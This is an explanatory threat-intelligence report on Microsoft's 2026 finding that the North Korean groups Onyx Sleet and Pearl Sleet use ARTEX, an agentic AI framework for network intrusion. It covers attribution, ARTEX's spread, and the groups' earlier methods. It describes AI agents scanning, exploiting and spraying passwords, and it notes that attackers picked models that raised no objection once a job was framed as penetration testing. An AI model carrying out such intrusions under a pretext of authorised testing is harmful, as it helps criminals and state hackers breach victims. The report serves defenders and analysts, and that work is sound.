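# North Korean State Hackers' Use of the ARTEX AI Attack Framework, as Reported by Microsoft in 2026

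## North Korea's hacking groups, Microsoft's names for them, and ARTEX in brief

Microsoft reported in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) that six hacking groups had added ARTEX to their tools, including two North Korean state groups it calls Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. ARTEX is open-source software for security testing in which AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion into a computer network to reach a goal that a person sets.

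That list came out on 25 November. Microsoft had already reported the North Korean part on 29 October in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), a survey of how eight North Korean groups use AI. Microsoft has published little about what either group did with ARTEX, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what they know about the groups and the program separately.

### What North Korea hacks for

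International sanctions restrict North Korea's trade and access to banks, and hacking is one way its government gets around them. Microsoft's survey, as summarised in Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026), gives the hackers three aims, which AI has not changed: money for the regime, strategic information and, in some cases, damage.

Much of the money comes from stolen cryptocurrency, which the analysis firm Chainalysis put at $2.02 billion for 2025, according to Infobae. Some comes from the wages of North Koreans who use invented identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes this as long-running misuse of access that employers have granted. OKDIARIO's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* lists the usual targets as cryptocurrency, finance and technology companies,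 software supply chains (suppliers and shared components that let an attacker reach many users at once), governments, and schools and universities.

38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) argues that the regime has long favoured tools that have a large effect for their price, and that AI fits this pattern. A free program that does part of a skilled intruder's work would also fit it rather well. That is a reason to expect North Korean interest in ARTEX, but it doesn't show what the hackers have gained from it.

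The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main military intelligence service, is the agency most often mentioned in connection with these operations. Its work includes hacking, espionage and covert operations abroad. A Yonhap news agency report carried by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo described Onyx Sleet as an organisation under the Bureau. The Korean sentence also names Pearl Sleet, but it is unclear whether the description covers that group.

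### Microsoft's names

Hacking groups rarely say who they are, so security companies group similar traces of intrusions, such as malware, rented servers and working habits, and name each cluster. Because each company sees different traces and picks its own names, one hacking group can have half a dozen names.

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, with a family name for each country whose hackers it tracks, such as Sleet for North Korea and Typhoon for China. An adjective before the family name distinguishes groups with different methods, infrastructure and objectives. Groups that Microsoft has not yet identified with high confidence get the temporary label Storm and a four-digit number. Microsoft later gives them a full name or merges them into a group that already has one. It sometimes links a Storm group to a country before then, and its naming list puts Storm-0940, one of the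 six ARTEX users, under China.

A Sleet name is therefore an attribution, a judgment about who is behind an intrusion. When Microsoft writes that Onyx Sleet did something, it is claiming that the activity matches a cluster it has followed before and that the cluster belongs to North Korea.

The April 2026 version of Microsoft's list contains twelve Sleet groups. The eight below are those in the October survey, with the main aliases Microsoft gives for them.

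| Microsoft's name | Microsoft's earlier name | Names from other companies, in Microsoft's list |
|---|---|---|
| Onyx Sleet | PLUTONIUM | Andariel, APT45, Silent Chollima, StoneFly, DarkSeoul |
| Pearl Sleet | LAWRENCIUM | none |
| Jade Sleet | Storm-0954 | Labyrinth Chollima |
| Coral Sleet | Storm-1877 | none |
| Jasper Sleet | Storm-0287 | none |
| Sapphire Sleet | COPERNICIUM | BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima, UNC1069, CryptoCore |
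| Diamond Sleet | ZINC | Lazarus, Labyrinth Chollima, Black Artemis |
| Emerald Sleet | THALLIUM | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima, Black Banshee |

The aliases do not match Microsoft's names one to one. The table lists Labyrinth Chollima, a name from the security company CrowdStrike, as an alias for both Diamond Sleet and Jade Sleet, and Microsoft's full list also gives it for Citrine Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. A CrowdStrike finding about Labyrinth Chollima could therefore concern any of these four groups. "Lazarus" is even more ambiguous, because Microsoft ties the name to Diamond Sleet alone, while journalists often use it for North Korean hackers in general. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have started to compare their names, and ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?* reports that they have matched more than 80 groups so far.

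Other equivalences between group names come from sources outside Microsoft. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) treats Jade Sleet as the group it tracks as TraderTraitor, a name missing from Microsoft's list.

Of the two ARTEX users in the table, Onyx Sleet's past activity is much easier to research. Searching for Andariel or APT45, two of its other names, turns up years of work by several companies and governments. Pearl Sleet's only other name is LAWRENCIUM, Microsoft's own older label, so there is no obvious way to connect the group with anyone else's research.

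### Agents and attack frameworks

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. Companies routinely pay for it. Testers use much the same software and methods as criminals, but under a contract that specifies which systems they may attack. The software does not enforce that contract, and hackers have long used testers' tools.

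A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can write prose and computer code and, given a description of a situation, choose a sensible next step, but by itself it only produces text. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and the tools to pursue it. For example, an agent with the goal of getting into a company's web server can work without a person typing each command. It runs a scanner against the server, reads in the output that one component is out of date, looks up the known flaws in that version, and tries to exploit one. If the attempt fails, it reads the error message and tries something else.

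An agentic attack framework is software that coordinates several AI agents and a set of hacking tools through the stages of an intrusion. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls these programs "agentic offensive frameworks" and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, considers them the third wave of AI-driven cyber threats. ARTEX is the most widespread, and others include Cairn and CyberStrikeAI.

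This class of tool has only recently become a practical problem. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* still described hackers' work with agents as early experimentation. Eight months later, Microsoft had a list of six groups using the same framework.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user connects it to an outside one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models among the options. On the attackers' installations that researchers have examined, the most common choice was the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because they showed no observable resistance when the user presented the job as penetration testing. ARTEX adds tools to the model, divides the work among agents, and records the systems they find.

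### ARTEX from July to November 2026

A developer using the name Autumn-27 put ARTEX on the code-sharing website GitHub in July 2026. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun gives the date as 26 July, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*. Microsoft and the FBI also say July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The interface was in Chinese. The Wall Street Journal has since identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

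ARTEX quickly became popular with legitimate users. Realtid reports that on 3 September it won a competition run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, ahead of about 150 teams. Within ten weeks of its release, it had between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Criminals adopted it about as quickly, and according to the FBI, malicious use had begun by August.

The case that made ARTEX notorious began on 27 September, three days after Autumn-27 released its last version. An intruder broke into a series of South Korean banks and lenders and took personal data on roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files on the attacker's servers and judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The investigation did not lead to North Korea. Park Sang-won, the head of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, said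 the program's Chinese origin does not indicate who is using it, since anyone in the world could download it. For the same reason, finding ARTEX in an intrusion cannot by itself show that North Koreans were involved, so Microsoft must have had other grounds for naming Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet.

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day Autumn-27 announced on GitHub that ARTEX would become closed source because of the misuse, with no further public versions or maintenance. The GitHub page later disappeared. In *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, Goh reported for Reuters that the developer opposed illegal use of the software, accepted no responsibility for it, and did not explicitly mention the bank attacks.

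It made little difference, because anyone can copy open-source code and other developers had already made forks, which are independent copies they can change and republish. One is called ScopeWeaver. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) notes that versions in several languages are still circulating, and on 24 November the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants.

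Several organisations have scanned the internet to count ARTEX installations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, the scanning company Censys reported on 5 November that 1,465 machines had an ARTEX control panel open to the public internet. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves about 815 that look like separate deployments. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that by 23 November the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation saw more than 4,200 servers running agentic attack frameworks of all kinds, 87% of which (around 3,650) were running ARTEX.

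The number probably grew a good deal in those weeks, since Infrawatch also saw a sharp rise in early November. But Censys and Shadowserver may have searched differently, so their two figures aren't a safe basis for calculating a growth rate. Not every server belongs to an attacker, because the frameworks also have legitimate uses in authorised testing, as Infosecurity Magazine points out about the Shadowserver count. Only 155 of the machines that Censys found, about one in ten, were also running something else that Censys classes as a threat. But scans can't detect installations behind a firewall, where a careful state group would presumably keep its own.

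Microsoft dates the North Korean use of ARTEX from late October, according to Segye Ilbo. The developer had withdrawn the original page about two weeks earlier, so the two groups must have either saved the code before 8 October or got it from one of the copies.

In November ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a version called ARTEX Pro. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* calls ThreatBook a China-based cybersecurity company, while Infosecurity Magazine places it in Singapore and Hong Kong. ThreatBook had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, and on 26 November it took the free version of that framework offline as well, citing attackers' growing use of such tools. It now offers ARTEX Pro and CyberStrikeAI Pro through a service called RedAgents. ThreatBook says the service is open only to companies whose identity it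 has verified, and it reserves the right to cut off customers who misuse the tools.

Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to any of the attacks. ARTEX Pro is also an unlikely source for the North Korean groups' first copies, because Microsoft had seen both groups using ARTEX before ARTEX Pro went on sale.

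## What Microsoft said about the two groups, and how well it is supported

Press accounts of Microsoft's two reports, the survey of 29 October 2026 and the ARTEX report of 25 November, do not identify any North Korean campaign that used ARTEX. They also give no victims, targets, break-in dates, losses or AI models for Onyx Sleet or Pearl Sleet. The public claim is therefore only that the two groups use the program, and almost all the support for it is Microsoft's own statement.

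### The survey of 29 October

The survey covered all kinds of AI, and ARTEX was one of many examples. Microsoft sorted eight groups into four stages by how much they used AI in their work, and called their overall use "high", according to Infobae. OKDIARIO lists the groups in each stage, and Segye Ilbo's *북한 해킹조직, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 대량 제작*, a Yonhap story, explains what the upper stages mean.

| Stage | Use of AI | Groups |
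|---|---|---|
| Emerging | First experiments | none |
| Expanding | In some tasks | Emerald Sleet |
| Accelerating | Spreading quickly through the group's work | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Operational | Part of the daily routine | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |

The stages describe how routine AI has become for a group, not how skilled the group is or how often it succeeds. The three groups at the top specialise in deceiving people, and a language model helps with that right away because it writes fluent messages and CVs.

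The "accelerating" rating of Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet isn't separate evidence that they use ARTEX, because a group can reach that stage without it. Diamond Sleet and Sapphire Sleet have the same rating, and accounts of the survey don't connect either of them with ARTEX. Other uses of AI could plausibly explain the ratings of Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Onyx Sleet had produced more than 100 PDF lures for South Korean users, very probably with an AI platform, and Microsoft thought Pearl Sleet had probably used AI tools to write and debug code.

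OKDIARIO reports that Microsoft had seen both groups using ARTEX in their operations since late October. Segye Ilbo also refers to operations and gives the same period. The survey came out on 29 October. If "late October" means the 20th or after, Microsoft had at most about nine days of activity to judge from, which is very little time to tell whether a group has adopted a tool or is trying it out.

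The groups can't have had ARTEX for long either, because it was only about three months old in late October 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* dates ARTEX to the summer of 2025, which is a year too early and would give the North Koreans more than a year of practice.

As OKDIARIO points out, nearly all the survey's conclusions are judgments with words such as "probably". They draw on Microsoft's telemetry (the activity records its products send back) and on reports from the rest of the industry. The claim about ARTEX is firmer because, in the press accounts, Microsoft presents it as something it has seen.

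That sentence nevertheless contains two claims. An analyst can check the first, that the software was ARTEX, from files on a server or from the requests the program sends. The second, that Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet ran it, is a judgment, like any use of a Sleet name, no matter how directly Microsoft watched the activity.

Microsoft said that people still direct the North Korean operations, which have not become fully autonomous. HeadTopics' *북한 연계 해킹, 가상자산 탈취·방산기술 유출에 AI 활용* adds that, on the evidence so far, Microsoft thinks the groups mainly use AI to do their existing work more efficiently. Microsoft did not give a number of victims or a sum of money for any of the eight groups. Apart from the coding tool Cursor and ARTEX, it did not say which AI platforms they use, so the language model behind the two groups' copies of ARTEX is unknown.

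### The list of 25 November

Four weeks later Microsoft devoted a report to ARTEX. Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying it has observed state-sponsored and financially motivated hackers "integrating ARTEX into their tooling". Microsoft introduces the six names with "such as", so they are examples, and it may know of other users.

In the opening summary of its post, Microsoft says these groups used ARTEX to speed up their existing work scouting networks, attacking passwords and other credentials, and exploiting web applications. It does not say which of the six groups used ARTEX for which kind of work, so the summary does not support a claim that Pearl Sleet, for example, used it to attack passwords.

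The public record differs a great deal from one name to the next.

| Group | Microsoft's description | Published detail on its use of ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese state | A campaign since September against hundreds of organisations, with dates, counts and methods |
| Storm-3358 | Financially motivated | A campaign since October against financial organisations, without a count of victims or losses |
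| Salt Typhoon | Linked to China | Its name on the list |
| Crystal Typhoon | Linked to China | Its name on the list |
| Onyx Sleet | Linked to North Korea | Use in operations since late October |
| Pearl Sleet | Linked to North Korea | Use in operations since late October |

It is therefore normal for the groups on this list to be described in little detail, and the press accounts don't link Salt Typhoon or Crystal Typhoon to any ARTEX campaign either. The detailed examples in the November report involve Storm-0940 or unnamed attackers. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes one in which an attacker stole data from a cloud service that stores keys, five minutes after an AI agent began searching GitHub for exposed secrets. This is probably the most striking case in the report, but nothing in the coverage ties it to North Korea.

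Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) calls Storm-3358 a financially motivated threat actor, as in effect does the headline of Jones (2026), *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector*. According to CafeF's *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng*, Microsoft places the group in Cambodia. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* opens with Chinese and North Korean state groups and lists Storm-3358 among the "Chinese-nexus actors". The group's members could be Chinese speakers, but that would not make it a state group.

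The mistake matters for North Korea as well. A gang that uses ARTEX to attack banks for money could look much like a North Korean fundraising operation, because the motive and the tool would be the same.

Microsoft had already named Storm-0940 on 21 October, the two North Korean groups on 29 October and Storm-3358 on 6 November when it published the November list, which TechRadar presents as the first confirmed names of ARTEX users. For Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, the list repeated an existing claim, and the coverage mentions no new evidence for it. The repetition still adds some support, because Microsoft had four more weeks to notice a mistake and kept both names.

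### From having the tool to breaking in

"Integrating ARTEX into their tooling" could mean that the hackers had installed the program on a rented server and connected it to a language model, that they had scanned a company with it, or that they had used it to break in and take data. The October wording is narrower, because using ARTEX in operations presumably means aiming it at real targets.

Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 ran an automated password spray, trying likely passwords against many accounts, but Microsoft saw no successful logons. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations, with more than 151,000 failed logons and a peak of 2,900 a minute.

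The same group did much better with credentials stolen from an application connected with ConnectWise, an American supplier of backup software. It tried them against more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments. Most attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access (control of an account that can change settings or read protected data) less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports Microsoft's caution that successful access did not necessarily mean the group had stolen customers' data.

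The attackers got in with stolen credentials, and ARTEX made it quicker to try them on thousands of customers. Help Net Security describes the password spray and the three-hour figure in consecutive sentences, which makes it look as if the 151,000 guesses had given them access. A group without stolen credentials might have got much less out of the program.

So a report that a group "used ARTEX" could mean anything from five days of failed guessing to control of a company's cloud accounts. Microsoft published enough about Storm-0940 to show how far its attacks got, but not enough about the North Korean groups.

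Microsoft would also probably notice a group using ARTEX before it noticed any successful break-in, because ARTEX does not hide its activity by default and sends bursts of varied requests and rapid retries that stand out in logs. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said agentic attack frameworks in general "trade stealth for speed". A group that tries ARTEX on a few well-monitored companies may be detected within minutes, whether or not it gets in. This is an inference from how the program behaves, as Microsoft has not said how it noticed the two groups.

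### Whether anyone else has reported it

Articles in Spanish, Korean, Japanese and English about the North Korean finding all relay Microsoft's two reports. None adds a second investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The Korean stories from Segye Ilbo and HeadTopics both take their account of how the hackers now use AI from Microsoft, even though South Korea is a main target of these hackers and has its own experts on them.

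Several organisations have investigated ARTEX for themselves, and their published findings point elsewhere or to nobody in particular:

- CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese speaker in the South Korean bank attacks. Later, in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), it attributed a separate campaign to a group whose surname, Panda, is its label for China. Its label for North Korea is Chollima.
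- Google said on 30 October that it had met ARTEX and similar frameworks while helping organisations respond to intrusions. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* relays this without a country or a group.
- Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. One campaign went after cryptocurrency exchanges, which would suit North Korea, but *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes the attribution as unclear.

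TechRadar also mentions thefts from three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, by unidentified attackers who apparently used ARTEX. The FBI's alert is a technical overview of the program, so it helps a company recognise ARTEX regardless of who is running it.

None of this contradicts Microsoft, because each company sees different activity. Microsoft sees its own cloud and the machines that run its security products, CrowdStrike sees its customers, and Amazon sees whatever reaches its decoys. A language model's developer can sometimes see what users ask for, but not when they run an open model privately. Infobae reports that Microsoft itself warned that no single company's telemetry shows all of the activity. Two groups that had been using the program for a few weeks could easily have appeared in only one company's records.

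Microsoft's findings would be easier to check if the AI model were known, because the provider of a commercial model can search its logs and confirm or dispute a report. CrowdStrike named DeepSeek in the Vapor Panda case and, according to CafeF, linked the attacks on South Korean banks to Anthropic's Claude. For Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, outsiders don't know which provider to ask, or whether a provider was involved.

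Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells the Defender products that it recommends against ARTEX. That is a good reason to want the evidence made public, but a weak reason to think Microsoft made up two of the six names on its list, especially since it has followed Onyx Sleet for years and would lose credibility if it were wrong. A finding based on an independent investigation by South Korea's National Intelligence Service, or by a South Korean security company such as AhnLab, Genians or S2W, would be much stronger evidence than more articles about the same two reports.

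### Tying a shared tool to a group

The presence of ARTEX is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, because so many people have copies that it is about as likely to turn up whoever is responsible. Finding it on a server that attacked a bank barely changes the odds between a Chinese state group, a gang in Cambodia and a North Korean unit.

The traces that ARTEX leaves identify the program, not its user. @IT describes two default strings, "artex-enrich" and "norma", that may appear in the requests ARTEX sends to websites. Anyone can change these strings, and they would be the same for every user who didn't.

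Microsoft seems to follow this reasoning itself. Before its October report on Storm-0940, investigators had found ARTEX in the attacks on South Korean financial institutions and in Japan, where Republic World reports that six overseas servers were targeting about 80 businesses. Microsoft did not attribute those attacks to Storm-0940, although the group had been using ARTEX since September. According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft relied on other indicators from its investigation to connect Storm-0940's password spray with the abuse of the ConnectWise credentials.

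South Korean police gave examples of such indicators in April 2024, when they announced that the North Korean groups Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky had hacked about ten defence companies. HeadTopics reports that the police relied on internet addresses, malware and methods of attack.

Microsoft (2024) reported that Onyx Sleet has a large set of custom remote access trojans, which let an intruder control a computer from a distance, and regularly issues new variants of them. It also reported that the group often rents its command servers or runs them on cloud systems it has broken into. There would be a strong link between ARTEX and the group if ARTEX ran from a server that was already controlling one of these trojans, or if one of the trojans appeared on a machine soon after ARTEX had broken into it. Either could explain why Microsoft listed Onyx Sleet, but this is guesswork, because the published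 accounts don't give Microsoft's grounds.

Such links can be misleading. A hosting company may rent the same address to someone else a month later, and two intruders can use one hacked server without knowing of each other. Custom malware is better evidence because outsiders don't usually have it, but related groups may share it. Microsoft noted in 2024 that Onyx Sleet had affiliations with other North Korean groups, so the attribution to North Korea may well be safer than the attribution to Onyx Sleet in particular. HeadTopics also warns that security companies' names for the groups don't show how North Korea organises its hackers.

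ARTEX can also produce evidence against its user. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains that the program keeps a database of the systems it has found and of every goal, step and weakness in an attack. An investigator who obtained that database could read what the operator had asked for and compare the list of targets with a group's earlier victims. An investigator could realistically obtain one because some operators are careless. CafeF reports that 32 of the ARTEX machines in Censys's count also had folders of attack tools open to anyone. ARTEX agents also sent records of their own campaigns to Amazon's decoys.

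In other ways, ARTEX probably makes attribution harder. Analysts have long told groups apart partly by habits such as the order in which intruders type commands, the mistakes they repeat and the hours they work. With ARTEX, the language model chooses most of the commands, and the agents can work around the clock. Two groups running the same copy with the same model would probably leave more similar traces than two teams working by hand. Analysts would then have to rely more on what people still do themselves, such as choosing targets, renting servers and writing their own malware.

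## Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet before ARTEX

Investigators have recorded many of Onyx Sleet's targets, servers and malware programs, but the public record on Pearl Sleet is only a few sentences long. Microsoft first noticed Onyx Sleet in 2014. The fullest public account of its methods is *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign*, an advisory that the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other American agencies released in July 2024 with South Korean and British partners. The agencies wrote that the group had been developing remote access trojans for 15 years, so it was probably active by about 2009.

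### What Onyx Sleet steals

The group started with destructive attacks on American and South Korean organisations and later moved to espionage and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. The agencies place it in the 3rd Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, with bases in Pyongyang and in Sinuiju on the Chinese border. They judge that one of its main jobs is to collect information needed for North Korea's nuclear and defence programmes.

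| Industry | Examples of the information Onyx Sleet looks for |
|---|---|
| Defence | Tanks, self-propelled howitzers, combat ships, submarines, torpedoes |
| Aerospace | Fighter aircraft, drones, missiles and missile defence, satellites, radar |
| Nuclear | Uranium processing and enrichment, waste storage, power plants, research institutes |
| Engineering | Shipbuilding, robot arms, 3D printing, metal casting, machining |

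Much of this is routine paperwork, such as contract specifications, design drawings and bills of materials, which list every part of a product. Drawings and parts lists can help a country build machines or weapons that sanctions keep it from buying.

Microsoft names India, South Korea and the United States as the group's main target countries. In December 2023, South Korean authorities blamed the group for stealing more than 1.2 terabytes of data from defence contractors. In May 2024, it targeted South Korean educational institutions and construction companies. It has also shown an interest in online gambling sites, which Microsoft thought might be a source of money for the state or for the hackers themselves.

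### How Onyx Sleet breaks in

Microsoft observed in 2024 that Onyx Sleet follows much the same sequence of steps for long periods while replacing its malware and servers.

How the group picks its victims is the least documented part of its methods. CISA and its partners think it probably uses public scanning tools that show which web servers run vulnerable software. It also studies published software flaws, known as "n-day" flaws, and the advisory lists more than 40 that it has researched, the oldest from 2017. A fix usually exists for such flaws, so an attacker needs a victim who hasn't installed it. The best known is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of programs. In October 2023 the group used another, in the software-building tool TeamCity, to run its own code on a server and take administrative control of it. The agencies say the group has attacked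 many organisations at once this way.

Microsoft found Onyx Sleet using custom exploits in South Korea against a remote desktop program and three security products, including one meant to detect intruders on a company's computers. That takes more skill than running a published exploit. So Onyx Sleet could already get past some serious defences by 2024, and any benefit from ARTEX would add to that ability.

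The group also gains access through lures, sending people zip archives containing Windows shortcut files or small scripts that install malware when the recipient opens them. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that exploits had largely replaced targeted phishing, but the group was still using lures in August and September 2026, when it made the AI-assisted PDFs for South Korean users.

After breaking into a web server, the hackers usually install a web shell, a program that lets them send the server commands over the internet. They set up scheduled tasks to keep their access after a restart, and explore the system with commands built into Windows or Linux. They seem to type many of these commands by hand, and the agencies took their frequent typing errors as a sign that the hackers improvise instead of copying from a playbook. Several of the group's malware samples also contain the phrase "Microsoft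 Cooperation" instead of "Microsoft Corporation".

The hackers then steal credentials. They use Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows, and sometimes change a computer's settings first so that it stores credentials they can take. They also try to steal NTDS.dit, the database that stores a Windows network's accounts. An intruder with a copy can try to crack the passwords of everyone in the organisation without connecting to the network again.

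They use those accounts to move to other machines, often through Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. They record keystrokes, copied text and open windows. On important machines they install their own remote access trojans. One, TigerRAT, has been in use since 2020 and can record keystrokes and the screen. The advisory lists more than 20 names for such programs, although Microsoft treats two of them, ValidAlpha and Black RAT, as the same program.

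Finally, they look for files to steal. Some of their malware searches computers for defence-related words in English and Korean. The hackers compress what they find into archives and upload it to cloud storage, sometimes by logging into their own storage account from inside the victim's network, which can look to a network administrator like an employee saving work online.

An operation like this involves a lot of repetitive work, such as checking servers for known flaws, mapping a network and trying stolen passwords. Other tasks depend on knowing what the North Korean government wants. The keyword searches reduce the number of files to review, but an intruder still has to recognise that one drawing among thousands matters to a submarine programme.

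### Open-source tools before ARTEX

Onyx Sleet used other open-source attack software before ARTEX. In January 2024 Microsoft identified a campaign in which the group used Sliver, a free framework for controlling computers after a break-in. The hackers signed their copy with an invalid certificate in the name of Tableau, a data-analysis program, to make it look like ordinary software. The campaign compromised several aerospace and defence organisations between October 2023 and June 2024. The group has also used masscan, which scans large parts of the internet quickly, and Ngrok, which creates a tunnel into a private network.

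The group adopted Sliver, a free framework, and used it in successful espionage, which makes the ARTEX report easier to believe. But ARTEX chooses many of the steps itself, whereas Sliver carries out its operator's orders, and a group that likes to improvise at the keyboard may not want to give up that much control.

According to CISA and its partners, the group has also used open-source malware to conceal its identity, at times with "great success." The agencies link such malware to the group through custom programs found alongside it and servers that overlap with earlier operations.

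ARTEX floods its target with requests by default. In this respect it is an odd choice for Onyx Sleet, which encrypts and disguises its malware and runs as much of it as possible in a computer's memory, where it leaves fewer traces. The group would have to change the program, keep it for jobs where detection doesn't matter much, or accept more risk than usual.

### Maui ransomware and the hospitals

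The best evidence of how Onyx Sleet pays for its work comes from a U.S. criminal case. On 24 July 2024, a grand jury in Kansas City, Kansas, indicted Rim Jong Hyok, a North Korean who prosecutors say worked for the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks* identifies Rim and his alleged co-conspirators as the group that companies call Andariel, Onyx Sleet and APT45. It also notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

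According to the charges, the hackers used ransoms from hospitals to fund attacks on military targets. They broke into the networks of American hospitals and other health care providers and encrypted their files with Maui, a program the Bureau had developed. They then left a note with a cryptocurrency address for the ransom. ABC News' *Justice Department indicts North Korean military hacker for extorting hospitals* (2024) dates one break-in, at a Kansas hospital, to 4 May 2021. Fierce Healthcare's *US indicts North Korean hacker for leading ransomware attacks against hospitals* places the attacks in 2022, so the campaign probably ran across both years. The same article counts 17 targeted entities in 11 states, some of which may not have been hospitals. The Justice Department says the attacks kept health care providers from giving patients full and timely care.

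People in Hong Kong helped to launder the ransoms. In at least one case they changed the cryptocurrency into Chinese yuan, and someone then withdrew the cash from an ATM in China beside the Sino-Korean Friendship Bridge. The bridge connects the Chinese city of Dandong with Sinuiju, one of the two cities where CISA and its partners place the group's unit. The withdrawal may therefore have taken place near the hackers' base, though the indictment doesn't show who collected the money.

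The hackers used some of the proceeds to rent virtual private servers, which are data-centre computers controlled over the internet. They used these to attack American, South Korean and Taiwanese defence contractors, two US Air Force bases and a Chinese energy company. Fortune (2024) lists NASA among the targets, and the Justice Department specifies NASA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog. The Chinese target is a little surprising, given how much the laundering depended on people and cash machines in China.

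The hackers got in mostly through known flaws that the victims hadn't fixed, including Log4Shell, and took terabytes of data. According to the Justice Department, the data included unclassified information on US government employees, "old technical information" about military aircraft, intellectual property, and limited material on maritime and uranium-processing projects.

The known sums are small. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the interception of about $114,000 in cryptocurrency along with the indictment, and the FBI had seized about $500,000 earlier. Even if the ransoms totaled several times that, they would be far less than the billions in cryptocurrency that other North Korean groups have stolen. But a few hundred thousand dollars would rent many servers, and the ransoms mattered because they gave an espionage unit its own money in a form it could use to rent equipment abroad.

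CISA and its partners also say that the group funds its espionage through ransomware attacks on American health care. They sometimes saw it carry out ransomware and espionage operations on the same day or against the same victim. This makes it hard to sort its intrusions by motive. The group may attack a hospital only for money, but it can steal drawings from a defence supplier and then demand a ransom.

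The Hacker News' *Lazarus Group Uses Medusa Ransomware in Middle East and U.S. Healthcare Attacks* (2026) credits Andariel with two custom ransomware families besides Maui, SHATTEREDGLASS and H0lyGh0st, and says the group's attacks from 2021 on reached South Korea, Japan and the United States. Microsoft reported that Onyx Sleet shared infrastructure with a group it calls Storm-0530, and that both groups developed and used ransomware in late 2021 and 2022.

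### Onyx Sleet since the indictment

The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information on Rim's identity or whereabouts, and Microsoft took technical measures to block the group from victims' networks. But in October 2024, three months after Rim's indictment, the security company Symantec reported suspected extortion attempts by the group against American companies.

The same month, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, linked the group to an attack with Play, ransomware that other criminals had developed. The Hacker News treats this as Andariel's move from its own ransomware to a ready-made program. That may be right, but the North Koreans could instead have broken in and passed their access to the people who ran Play. They would then have earned money from ransomware without running it themselves.

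Other North Korean hackers have made a similar change. Moonstone Sleet had its own ransomware, called FakePenny, but later probably used Qilin to attack South Korean financial companies. Qilin is ransomware as a service, meaning its developers let other criminals use it for a fee or a share of the ransom. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, thinks the hackers are being pragmatic and see no reason to build a program when a proven one is available. The same reasoning applies to ARTEX, which is free and doesn't require them to pay its developer a share.

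Symantec's case from February 2026 is a poor fit for Onyx Sleet. North Korean hackers used the Medusa ransomware against an organisation in the Middle East and failed in an attempt on an American health care provider. The extortion resembled Andariel's earlier attacks, but Symantec attributed it to Lazarus without tying it to a subgroup. The attackers also used Comebacker, a backdoor that The Hacker News describes as exclusive to Lazarus, a group it equates with Diamond Sleet. Medusa's operators had listed four American health care and non-profit victims since November 2025, with an average demand of $260,000, but it is unknown how many of those attacks were North Korean.

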